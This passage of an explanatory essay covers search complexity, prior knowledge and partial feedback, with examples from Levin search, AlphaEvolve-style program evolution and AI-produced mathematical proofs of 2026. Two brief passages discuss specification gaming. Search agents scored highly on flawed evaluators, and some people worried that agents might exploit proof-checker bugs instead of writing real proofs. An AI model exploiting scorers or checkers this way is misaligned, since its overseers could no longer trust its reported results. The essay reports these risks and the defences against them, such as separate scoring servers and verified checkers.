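The best code for someone who knows D describes h in K(h|D) bits, so the best prior gives h a probability of about 2^(−K(h|D)). The number of tries then falls from about 2^K(h) to about 2^K(h|D). The exponent drops by K(h) − K(h|D), which is the algorithmic mutual information I(h:D).

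If a law is 60 bits long and the searcher's prior knowledge supplies 45 of them, 15 bits remain, or about 33,000 candidates. Wrong beliefs can lengthen the search. An astronomer who is sure that planets move in combinations of circles might give an ellipse a probability of 2^(−80). The search would then take about a million times as long as a blind one, which would give the ellipse a probability of 2^(−60).

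| Searcher | Probability of the right law | Tries | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 2^(−60) | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| Well informed | 2^(−15) | 33,000 | 33 millionths of a second |
| Misled | 2^(−80) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |
| Misled, but half the tries are blind | about 2^(−61) | 2.3 × 10^18 | 73 years |

The last row shows how averaging two priors protects a searcher against a bad one. Every candidate keeps at least half the probability that the better prior gives it, so the search takes at most twice as long as it would with that prior alone. With this protection, the well-informed searcher would need one more bit and about 66,000 tries. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) analyses the method for a more general kind of search.

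### Conceptual jump size

Candidates also differ in how long they take to test. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, written in the 1980s, Solomonoff (2013) compares choosing which candidate to test next to choosing bets in a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but the prices and chances of winning differ. A gambler who always takes the bet with the highest chance of winning per dollar spends the least, on average, before winning. Similarly, a searcher minimizes the average search time by testing candidates in decreasing order of p/t, where p is the probability that a candidate is right and t is the time needed to generate and test it.

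A searcher rarely knows t in advance, but universal search does not need it and finds a solution in less than 2t/p. Ray Solomonoff called the ratio t/p the "conceptual jump size", according to Grace Solomonoff's notes. He proved that the method is within a factor of two of the fastest possible, provided that the prior contains everything the searcher knows about the problem. He warned that this does not solve artificial intelligence, because putting all that knowledge into a prior is most of the work.

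The size of a jump therefore depends on what the searcher has already learned. In one of Solomonoff's examples, a machine has to learn what arithmetic signs mean from lines such as "35, 41, +: 76". It writes programs with seven symbols, three for the items it reads and four for the arithmetic operations. The right program for this line is "first item, second item, add", and a machine with no experience gives it a probability of 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7, or 1 in 343. After a number of such lines, the machine has learned that every successful program starts with the first and second items and that the sign predicts the operation, so it gives the right program for the next line a probability close to one.

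More generally, a searcher can find the parts that recur in its past solutions and give them short codes. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff calculates that halving the length of a solution's code increases its probability to the square root of what it was, so a solution that would have taken a trillion tries takes a million.

Solomonoff wanted to teach machines with training sequences, in which each problem is a small enough jump from the ones before. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he remarks that faster computers make such sequences easier to write because they allow larger jumps. But a teacher can only arrange steps towards answers they already know. For answers nobody knows, Grace Solomonoff's notes suggest running short searches on all available data and using the occasional successes as the training sequence. According to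 the notes, this would be very slow.

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* tested the idea on a small scale. The system spends half its time on programs that begin with its latest successful program, and half on programs built from scratch. It first learned to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Over the next few days, it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Reusing the earlier program made part of this search 1,000 times faster, a saving of ten bits. Schmidhuber chose the first task because its solution is similar in structure to that of the second. He also warns that earlier systems, which raised the probability of whatever had just worked, could become slower at the next problem.

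### Searching a tree with a policy

A long proof or plan consists of many steps, and a searcher may have useful expectations about each of them. Orseau and colleagues call such expectations a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next step a probability. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, always extends the path with the lowest value of d/π, where d is the number of steps in the path and π is its probability. The number of positions it examines before it finds a solution is at most

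min d(n) / π(n)

where the minimum is over all the paths n that lead to a solution.

The proof resembles the one for universal search. Let c be the value of d/π for the best solution. Every path explored before this solution has a value of at most c, so a path with probability π has at most cπ steps. The probabilities of the paths' end points add up to at most 1, so the paths have at most c steps in total. Ranking paths by probability alone would not work, because if a branch continued forever without further choices, its probability would never fall and the search might never leave it.

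If a solution has 20 steps with four options at each, a search with no prior knowledge has an upper bound of 20 × 4^20, or about 22 trillion positions. If the policy gives the right option a probability of 80 per cent at each step, the whole path has a probability of 1.2 per cent and the bound falls to about 1,700. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) also proves a lower bound for the same algorithm. In a tree with two equally likely options at every step, the lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of roughly d, the number of steps in the solution, so the upper bound is not far from the number of positions the algorithm actually searches.

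Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A neural network trained on other levels supplied the policy.

| Method | Levels solved | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search without knowledge, up to 100,000 positions a level | 88 | 94 million |
| One random attempt by the network | 669 | 94,000 |
| Up to 100 attempts | 866 | 3.3 million |
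| Up to 200 attempts | 881 | 5.8 million |
| Tree search guided by the network | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| The same, with 1 per cent of each choice left to chance | 1,000 | 5.0 million |

Applying the same safeguard at each step, by adding a little randomness, reduced the total because the network was badly wrong about a few levels.

### Repeated sampling

The network solved only 15 more levels in its second hundred attempts. Its chance of success must have varied widely, from near certainty on most levels to almost nothing on the hardest, because with the same 67 per cent chance on every level it would have solved practically all of them in ten attempts.

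Language models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix real software faults and used automatic tests to check the fixes. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each. Across several kinds of task, the share of problems solved often grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts.

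The 1/P rule explains this growth if the chances of success are spread over many orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves problems whose chances are about a tenth as high, which is equivalent to gaining 3.3 bits of knowledge. At this rate, 250 attempts make up for only eight missing bits. The benefit of more sampling also depends on the verifier. Where Brown and colleagues had no automatic check and picked an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the results stopped improving after several hundred samples.

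Tree search can also guide a language model by treating each reasoning step as a move, as *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) does. The search can then return to a promising line of reasoning instead of starting again.

### Information as speed

Achille and Soatto build a theory of learning on this relation between probability and time. They consider problems with a verifier, where a solver can always find a solution by trying every candidate. Learning can make such a solver faster, but not more accurate in the end.

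To measure speed, they need a definition of time that a lucky guess cannot distort. Suppose a solver must find a 60-bit key. One version tries all 2^60 keys. Another guesses the first 20 bits at random and tries all 2^40 ways to complete them. Its runs are a million times shorter, but only one in a million succeeds, so it is no better. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a successful run by its probability, and call the result proper time:

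τ(h) = T(h) / ν(h)

Here h is the run that leads to the solution, such as a chain of reasoning. Its length is T(h), and the solver produces it with probability ν(h). Both versions of the key search have a proper time of 2^60.

Now let the solver learn from data D, which changes the probability of the run to ν(h|D). The length of the run cancels out, and the speed-up is

τ(h) / τ(h|D) = ν(h|D) / ν(h) = 2^I(h:D)

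so its logarithm is the number of bits by which D shortens the description of the solution. Achille and Soatto say themselves that this is simple algebra once one has the definition of proper time. It applies to anything that changes the probabilities, including training, retrieved documents and hints in a prompt. Ten bits of good advice make the search about 1,000 times faster, and a complete plan leaves nothing to search for.

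For a real model, I(h:D) depends on how well that model uses the data, and it can be negative, as it is for the misled searcher in the table (−20 bits). Strict algorithmic mutual information describes an ideal learner that finds every pattern in D, which no computer can do for all data.

### A cap on what experience can teach

Achille and Soatto also prove that the complexity of the process that generates the problems limits the speed-up. Suppose the past problems and the new one come independently from the same process q. Past solutions can then help only by revealing what q is like, and K(q) bits are enough to describe q completely, so the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q). If a 30-bit rule generated all the laws of some toy universe, a searcher could find the next law at most about a billion (2^30) times faster than a searcher who had seen none, however many of those laws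 the first searcher had seen.

In the extreme case, the process picks laws by running random programs. The laws can be any length, but the process takes only a few lines to describe, so experience is almost useless. This is surprising because people usually expect a simple world to be easier to learn about. Experience helps most in a world with a great many facts that recur in new problems.

Human writing seems to be like that. According to an empirical regularity named after the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg, the information that one stretch of text shares with the next keeps growing with their length n, as n^β, where β is about 0.8 for natural language. Achille and Soatto assume that reasoning follows the same pattern. They derive a speed-up of

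T^β − βT / n^(1−β)

bits for a solution of T tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) after training on n tokens. They estimate that 100,000 training tokens are roughly enough for solutions of 10,000 tokens, and add that this is clearly too low for a model trained from scratch. Their own formula suggests that it is too low in any case. With β = 0.8, the full speed-up would be about 1,600 bits, and training on 100,000 tokens would fall short of it by 800. Coming within one bit would take about 3 × 10^19 tokens.

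Applying this to science requires assuming that undiscovered laws have as much in common with known ones as new text has with old text. The measurements behind Hilberg's law concern language, so they don't show whether this is true. If a law resembles nothing in the textbooks, I(h:D) is small no matter how many textbooks the searcher has read.

### Computing as a substitute for knowledge

A solver with unlimited computing power doesn't need to learn anything. Achille and Soatto use chess as an example: a program that could examine every possible continuation would play perfectly without training. They call such a solver a savant because it gets everything right without insight.

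A solver with a limited time budget needs at least log₂(T/B) bits of knowledge, where T is the blind search time and B is the budget. For the 60-bit law, a computer that tests a billion candidates a second gets through about 2^42 in an hour, so it needs at least 18 bits of knowledge to finish in that time. A computer 1,000 times faster needs only eight, and one a million times faster needs none. Achille and Soatto therefore recommend penalising a model for the time it takes during training. Otherwise, as computers get faster, a model may reach the same scores while learning less.

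All these results require a procedure that recognises a right answer. Achille and Soatto admit that this is a narrow setting, since most real problems also involve uncertainty about what counts as right. A bad prior only delays the answer when a proof checker can verify it. But when scientific data cannot single out one law, the searcher relies on its prior to choose among the candidates, and a bad prior can lead it to accept the wrong one.

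### Equations in disguise

Language models are trained on physics textbooks, so they may solve a textbook benchmark from memory. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for discovery with 239 problems of two kinds.

Of the 239 problems, 111 are known physics formulas solved for a different variable. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, would become a formula for the distance between two masses, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The set excludes any problem that a language model could solve without seeing data. The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. A formula for the rate of a chemical reaction, for instance, might add the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴) to the familiar term kA².

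Shojaee and colleagues tested four ways of using language models, with three fairly small models. The best combination of method and model found the right formula for 31.5 per cent of the disguised equations. Without data, no model found more than 7 per cent. The paper's best reported result on the problems with invented terms, 28.1 per cent, is for materials science alone. The best results were about 11 per cent in chemistry and 10 per cent in physics, and no single combination solved more than about 14 per cent of the problems across all the fields.

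The methods also did considerably worse on the disguised equations than on originals with the same number of symbols, even among formulas with no more than 15 nodes. Since the lengths matched, the difference must come largely from what the models already knew.

An ideal searcher would have found the disguised equations easily. There are only 100 original formulas, and solving each one for each of its variables gives a few hundred candidates, so identifying the right one takes about nine bits. The methods tested could call a language model 1,000 times per problem, yet they failed on more than two thirds of the problems. The training text contained the relevant knowledge, but this raised the probability of the right proposal much less than it could have. Better search procedures can recover some of this lost benefit. *AutoSR* (2026) reports a system that found all six of the disguised equations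 it was tested on, in 6 to 16 minutes each.

The invented terms remain much harder. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) uses only these problems, because the disguised equations may contain clues that the models learned in training. PySR, which uses no language model, found the right formula in 5.2 per cent of cases, and the best system with a language model did so in 12.7 per cent. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), every method scored below 10 per cent. These figures do not establish a trend, because each team used a different language model to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. The models listed in *Learning to Design SR Solvers* are also open, so its scores do not show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

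Formulas that fit the data well were often wrong. In materials science, one method that Shojaee and colleagues tested predicted every test point to within 10 per cent on 88 per cent of the problems, but found the right formula for only 4 per cent of them. Prior knowledge had helped it find formulas that passed this lenient check.

### Who paid for the knowledge?

All these measurements begin after the searcher has acquired its knowledge. One can object that the search takes no less work overall, because most of the work was done earlier, in training and in centuries of human science.

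In the Sokoban experiment, the network examined 3.5 billion positions during training, about 530 times as many as the guided search needed for all 1,000 levels. Orseau and colleagues respond that a blind search of a single level would examine about as many positions to reach a depth of 16 moves, if it didn't merge repeated positions, and that solutions are usually more than 30 moves long. They also tested LAMA, a planning program that uses general rules of thumb, which solved every level after examining 3.2 million positions and needed no training. That count leaves out the work human researchers did over many years to develop the rules.

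Achille and Soatto regard learning as a way of spreading the work of search over many problems. Suppose acquiring the 45 shared bits takes as much work as 10^20 tests. A blind search for one 60-bit law takes about 1.2 × 10^18 tests, so the learning would not be worthwhile for a single law. But once the bits are learned, each law that shares them takes only 33,000 more tests, and the total work falls below that of blind search by the 87th law.

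Whether the objection matters depends on the question. Someone who asks how fast machines can make discoveries from now on can leave out the work that produced existing knowledge, since it is already done and copying the knowledge to another machine takes very little effort. But to judge whether a machine could have made a past discovery by itself, we have to count everything that went into its training and check that the training data did not contain the answer, which is why some researchers train models only on old texts. The earlier work can also be spread only over discoveries that use the same knowledge, so it does little to shorten the search for the first law of an unfamiliar kind.

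The original discovery probably took far fewer tries than a blind search for the finished law would. Solomonoff points out that Newton's laws were much easier to find by building on Kepler's than they would have been directly from observations. If a 60-bit law can be reached in four steps of 15 bits, the whole search takes about 131,000 tries instead of about 10^18. This works only if the searcher can recognise each step as a success before knowing where it leads. Kepler could, because his laws fitted Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets long before anyone had a theory of gravitation.

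## How partial feedback splits a long search into short ones

Feedback on incomplete answers shortens a search as it proceeds, even for a searcher with no prior knowledge of the problem. A combination lock with 12 dials and 10 positions on each dial has 10^12 possible combinations. If the lock reacts only to the full code, a thief trying one combination a second needs up to 32,000 years to open it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, the thief needs at most ten tries per dial, or 120 in total, which takes two minutes.

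Suppose a description has two parts, one of a bits and the other of b bits. A searcher who can test only the whole description may need 2^(a+b) tests, while one who can test each part separately needs at most 2^a + 2^b. AI Feynman relied on the same arithmetic when it used symmetries to split formulas into parts. The size of the saving depends on how many bits the searcher has to get right between one piece of feedback and the next.

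| Dials that must be right together for a click | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 120 |
| 2 | 600 |
| 3 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 2 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion |

If each dial on a lock clicks when it is set correctly, an extra dial adds at most ten tries, so a lock with 120 dials takes at most 1,200. The length of a search depends mainly on its longest stretch without a signal.

A display of how many dials are right works just as well as clicks from individual dials, because the thief can turn one dial at a time and watch whether the number changes. Most computer searches get this kind of feedback, a single score for the whole candidate.

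### When the score helps and when it misleads

Partial feedback can split a search only if the score rises before the answer is complete and the parts stay right while others change. On a lock that clicks when a dial is set correctly, if turning dial 5 changed the correct position of dial 4, the earlier click from dial 4 would be useless. Repeated parts shorten the search further, since a thief who notices that the code begins 4-7-1-4-7-1 can guess the next three dials in one try.

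Some problems, such as hidden parity, give no signal until the end. Others give many signals that lead the searcher to a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves, although a much better one exists elsewhere.

Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues (2026) built puzzles of this misleading kind in *SailSearch*. Each one hides a system of parity equations, with three unknown bits per equation, in a network of points. The solver has to pick as many points as possible without picking two that are joined by a line, and it reaches the maximum only if its choices satisfy every equation. On the largest of the nine networks, the maximum is 999 points, and the best standard solver reached 984 in eight hours. None of the 154 runs on the nine networks reached the maximum.

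Despite the score of 98.5 per cent, about half of the definite bit values implied by the solvers' choices were wrong, as random guessing would give. Verma and colleagues calculated that an assignment that breaks only two equations differs from the right one in at least 86 to 404 bits, depending on the network. A program that recognises the hidden equations solves each puzzle by Gaussian elimination in less than 0.08 seconds.

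The same team, a human researcher with two language-model agents, also worked on Market Split, where variables that are either 0 or 1 must satisfy several equations at once. Setting every variable to one half satisfies each equation to within one half, so an approximate solution gives almost no information about which variables should be 0. The team restated the problem as a search through a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and found that the amount of work depended heavily on the choice of coordinates. In one test with 90 variables, the best coordinates reduced the work by a factor of 2^12, or 12 bits, compared with typical ones. Their algorithm divides its time among many sets of coordinates, and it solved 18 of 33 previously open benchmark problems.

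### Evolving programs with a language model

Program search applies the principle of the clicking lock to computer code. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how it uses the language model Gemini to write Python programs that may run to hundreds of lines. One cycle goes as follows:

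1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score.
2. A selection rule picks a few earlier programs from an archive.
3. The language model reads them and writes a new version, which may change one program or combine ideas from several.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The program and its score go into the archive, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

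AlphaEvolve's selection rule guards against local optima in two ways. It keeps the best program of each type, even if other types score higher, and it keeps several populations apart so that one successful family of programs cannot displace all the others.

Suppose the finished program differs from the starting one by 50 changes, each of which takes 20 bits to specify and raises the score by itself. A blind search would have 2^1000 candidates to try if it looked for all the changes at once, but at most about 52 million if it looked for them one at a time. If the language model proposes a right change once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to 5,000 attempts. Partial feedback and the model's prior knowledge multiply each other's effect here, and neither would be enough alone if the changes were long.

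DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch (2023) worked much the same way, with shorter programs. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions per dimension such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Listing 512 of the grid's 6,561 points takes about 2,600 bits. FunSearch looked for a short function that builds the set, so its search was much smaller than a search over sets of points would have been.

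FunSearch used millions of proposals from a fairly small language model, whereas AlphaEvolve's developers reported that thousands were enough with stronger models. Measured in the same way as prior knowledge, a thousandfold reduction is worth about ten bits. AlphaEvolve's developers gave it more than fifty open problems in mathematics, and it set new records on about one in five, according to *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026).

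### How much search machinery do strong models need?

In AlphaEvolve, people choose the selection rule before the run, and the language model only writes the next candidate. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested whether a strong model does better if it also runs the search. Their system uses a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code on its own. The agent chooses which past attempts to look up, which experiments to run, when to submit a candidate and when to give up on an approach.

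One test was to make a program for a simulated processor run in as few clock cycles as possible. The unoptimised version takes about 148,000. All five systems in the comparison used the same language model, Claude Opus 5.

| System | Who or what runs the search | Best after $25 | After $50 | After $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | fixed algorithm | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | fixed algorithm | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |
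| EvoX | algorithm that adapts within set limits | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | coding agent | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | coding agent | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |

AgentDiscover tested at most 100 candidates on each of eleven other tasks in mathematics and computer systems. It scored best on seven and tied for best on four. Its programs would also have won seven past programming contests against the original human competitors. A blind search with 100 tests can find an answer of only six or seven bits, so nearly all of the information in these programs must have come from the model and the scores.

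Farahbakhsh and colleagues developed the winning system, AgentDiscover, and most of their figures come from single runs. But they repeated nine of the tasks, and AgentDiscover had the best average on all nine. CORAL, which another team built, also lets an agent run the search, and its results partly support the same conclusion. It came second or tied for first on all eleven tasks, though EvoX beat it on the processor task. In a separate comparison that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, Gupta and colleagues tested 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets and found none that was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems.

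AgentDiscover still has a lot of machinery, but little of it dictates what the agent tries next. A database records every idea, candidate and score. When the agent had to read the same history from plain files, it made 1.4 times as many calls to the language model before submitting its first candidate. The agents wrote more than 2,500 database queries, and many retrieved the same information that the classical selection rules use, such as how often an idea had been tried and how well it had scored.

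A language model that has been reasoning along one line for hours tends to stay on it. After more than five candidates without progress, starting a new session with an empty context and the same database made improvements both more likely and larger. Advice from a second agent that read the logs helped further. In 15 trials, the next session beat the earlier record within two candidates 73 per cent of the time with this advice and 33 per cent without it. Running four agents in parallel found good solutions sooner but used no fewer resources overall.

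The database and evaluator are on a separate server, where the agent can't tamper with the scoring. But the evaluator itself can be flawed, and better searchers are better at finding whatever raises the score, including those flaws. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier research gave high scores to programs that didn't do the intended task. On a signal-processing problem, AgentDiscover scored 0.93 and CORAL scored 0.82. With a corrected evaluator, they scored 0.79 and 0.78, so most of AgentDiscover's lead had come from the flaw.

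### Proofs in pieces

Lemmas, the intermediate theorems that lead to the main one, give mathematicians partial feedback as they search for a proof. Without lemmas, a proof checker would only accept or reject the complete proof, like the lock without clicks. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, verifies each lemma separately. A proved lemma stays proved whatever happens to the rest of the argument, and later lemmas can use it.

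A project on Fermat's Last Theorem shows the scale this makes possible. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had translated the whole proof into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that its model Claude did so in 11 days, working largely on its own. The result has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, about 440 lines per theorem.

Splitting the search cannot explain this by itself. Even if each line contained only ten bits of new information, 440 lines would contain 4,400 bits. A computer made of the whole universe could not search blindly through much more than 400 bits, so the model must have given the right lines a high probability.

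The published proof also gave Claude most of the stages. For an open problem, nobody knows the stages in advance. Lean can check that a lemma is true, but not whether it helps prove the theorem, so a searcher could go on proving useless lemmas indefinitely.

An attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026 faced this difficulty. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. If true, it would give precise estimates of how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude failed to prove it but made unexpected progress on a related problem, raising the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

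*Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026) reports that all 650 ideas from the first round failed. The final paper has about 35 pages, perhaps 35,000 tokens, so the model wrote roughly 900 output tokens for each token in the paper. That ratio is an overhead of about ten bits (log₂ 900), for a text that would take hundreds of thousands of bits to write down.

Earlier in the year, success on open problems had been rare. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises a paper from May about a system that uses language models to propose proof strategies and Lean to verify each step. The system attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

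OpenAI followed in October with a far larger release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company set its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which it counted 63 per cent as fully solved. They estimate, very roughly, that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost between $100 and $1,000. Search cost also includes failed attempts, and if each of those cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result rises to between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still very low for an open problem.

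### The long proofs of late 2026

Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove some of the autumn's results. Scientific American reported in September that OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can "blow up", giving an infinite speed at some points, and had certified the proof in Lean. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) summarises further results that the company announced on 26 October. They included a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but in their report Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. Any account of the search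 should also include that work, because it shortened the search that remained.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved on 24 November, concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. It said that the number of steps needed to get from any corner of a polytope to any other along its edges never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture.

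Nobody could have found the counterexample by testing shapes one after another. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) puts the smallest polytope that the proof constructs in dimension 10^(10^19), a figure that came from an AI system. Writing that number out would take ten billion billion digits. But the description of the polytope and the proof that it is a counterexample fit into 57 pages, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). The model therefore had to search among descriptions rather than shapes, as FunSearch did with cap sets. Faisal notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human guidance.

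The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released on 20 November, is much longer. It has 17 million lines of Lean. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the proof in a form that independent checkers can read. The compressed files take up 7.7 gigabytes, or about 62 billion bits. One checker checked all 1.5 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80.

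Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used to find the proof, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, but blind search could not have found it on any computer. The 62 billion bits overstate the difficulty, since a search needs to find only one proof and much shorter ones may exist. Alpöge expects massive simplifications. However, even a computer made of the whole universe could find the proof by blind search only if it shrank to about 400 bits, or one 80-character line of text.

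Something must therefore have guided the search very strongly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Alpöge that describes some of this guidance. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system, and the new argument descends from one of those proofs. Alpöge first combined two ideas in a toy setting, a simplified problem where it was easy to see whether they worked, and then steered Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem. From there Claude made dozens of suggestions that Alpöge found astonishing. The statement's timeline starts on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had just released, and ends on 16 November.

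Like a click, the toy setting confirmed part of the idea before the whole proof existed. We can't tell from the statement how much of the guidance came from Alpöge, from Claude's training and from the search itself. One success also doesn't show that the next problem will have equally useful halfway stages. Nothing from OpenAI's model was published on about nine tenths of the 4,000 problems in the October release.

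### Can a search fool a proof checker?

A proof checker is much harder to game than a score, but a search can still exploit an error in it. In 2026, AI models found a spate of bugs in Lean's core and in other proof checkers, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. As a precaution, he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

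The other weak point is the formal statement, because a valid proof does not establish the intended theorem if the formal version differs from what mathematicians meant. In OpenAI's October release, 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but Leech and colleagues noted at the time that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

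For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers both risks. Experts had vetted the formal statement in Lean's standard library beforehand, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. All this took about a day, and nobody had to understand the argument to do it.

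### Laws of nature give weaker signals

Empirical science rarely has a verifier this good. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AgentDiscover also needs an automatic score for every candidate, so it can't be used on many scientific questions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

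Proofs and scientific laws also differ in how reliable their partial results are. A proved lemma stays true, so a searcher can build a proof piece by piece without retracting earlier pieces. But a law that fits part of the data may turn out to be wrong, along with everything built on it. Laws do have a natural partial score, because a formula that captures some of the pattern shortens the corrections in the two-part code. Where effects add up, as when several planets pull on a comet, a searcher can find the largest, subtract it and look for the next. But following a rising score may also lead to a local optimum, which no checker will reject.

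For well over a thousand years, astronomers described the planets' paths as combinations of circles. They could always make such a model more accurate by adding another circle, but these improvements never led them to the ellipse. Kepler, too, first built a model of Mars's orbit from circles. It matched most of Tycho Brahe's observations to within 2 minutes of arc, but at some points it was off by 8 minutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Earlier astronomers could not have noticed so small an error, but Tycho's measurements were accurate enough to show it. Kepler threw the model away and spent several more years on the problem, trying egg-shaped orbits before he arrived at the ellipse.

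## Could a machine have found relativity?

Kepler needed Tycho's unusually accurate measurements to move from circular orbits to elliptical ones. Some writers think that a powerful enough machine would need far less data. The best-known version of this view is in *That Alien Message* (2008), a parable by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply, and a long argument followed in the comments.

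General relativity is the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. According to the theory, matter and energy curve space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path through them.

Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, and he asks the reader to imagine infinite computing power. By that standard the claim is almost trivial, because such a reasoner already considers general relativity, along with every other computable theory, before it sees any frames. The frames only change the probabilities. But Yudkowsky also thinks our own civilisation would come up with the theory if it had ten years to study each frame. That claim is about a searcher with limited computing power, and whether it is right depends on how long the theory's description is, what the frames can show, and how the searcher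 would find the right idea.

### How long is the theory?

Einstein's field equation is

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, T_ik describes the matter and energy in them, and κ is a constant. Written with the operators first and the minus sign absorbed into κ, the equation has 11 symbols. Newton's F = Gm₁m₂/r² also has 11, so each equation takes 55 bits at five bits a symbol.

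But most of Einstein's symbols are abbreviations. R_ik, for example, stands for a long combination of the rates at which g_ik changes from place to place. By a rough count, spelling out the abbreviations and adding the rule for how bodies fall brings the total to about 120 symbols, or 600 bits. Even this count assumes calculus, four dimensions and some way of describing matter.

Two people discussing the claim online guessed how long a complete program for general relativity would be, though neither wrote one. One guessed under a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. The other guessed under 500 lines of Python, given unlimited computing power. At 30 characters per line, 500 lines would be 15 kilobytes, 15 times the first limit.

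| What the searcher already has | Length of the theory | Candidates of that length | Time to test them all at 10^18 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature as a ready-made symbol | 55 bits | 3.6 × 10^16 | 0.04 seconds |
| Calculus | about 600 bits | 4 × 10^180 | 10^155 years |
| A general programming language | up to 8,000 bits | 10^2408 | 10^2383 years |

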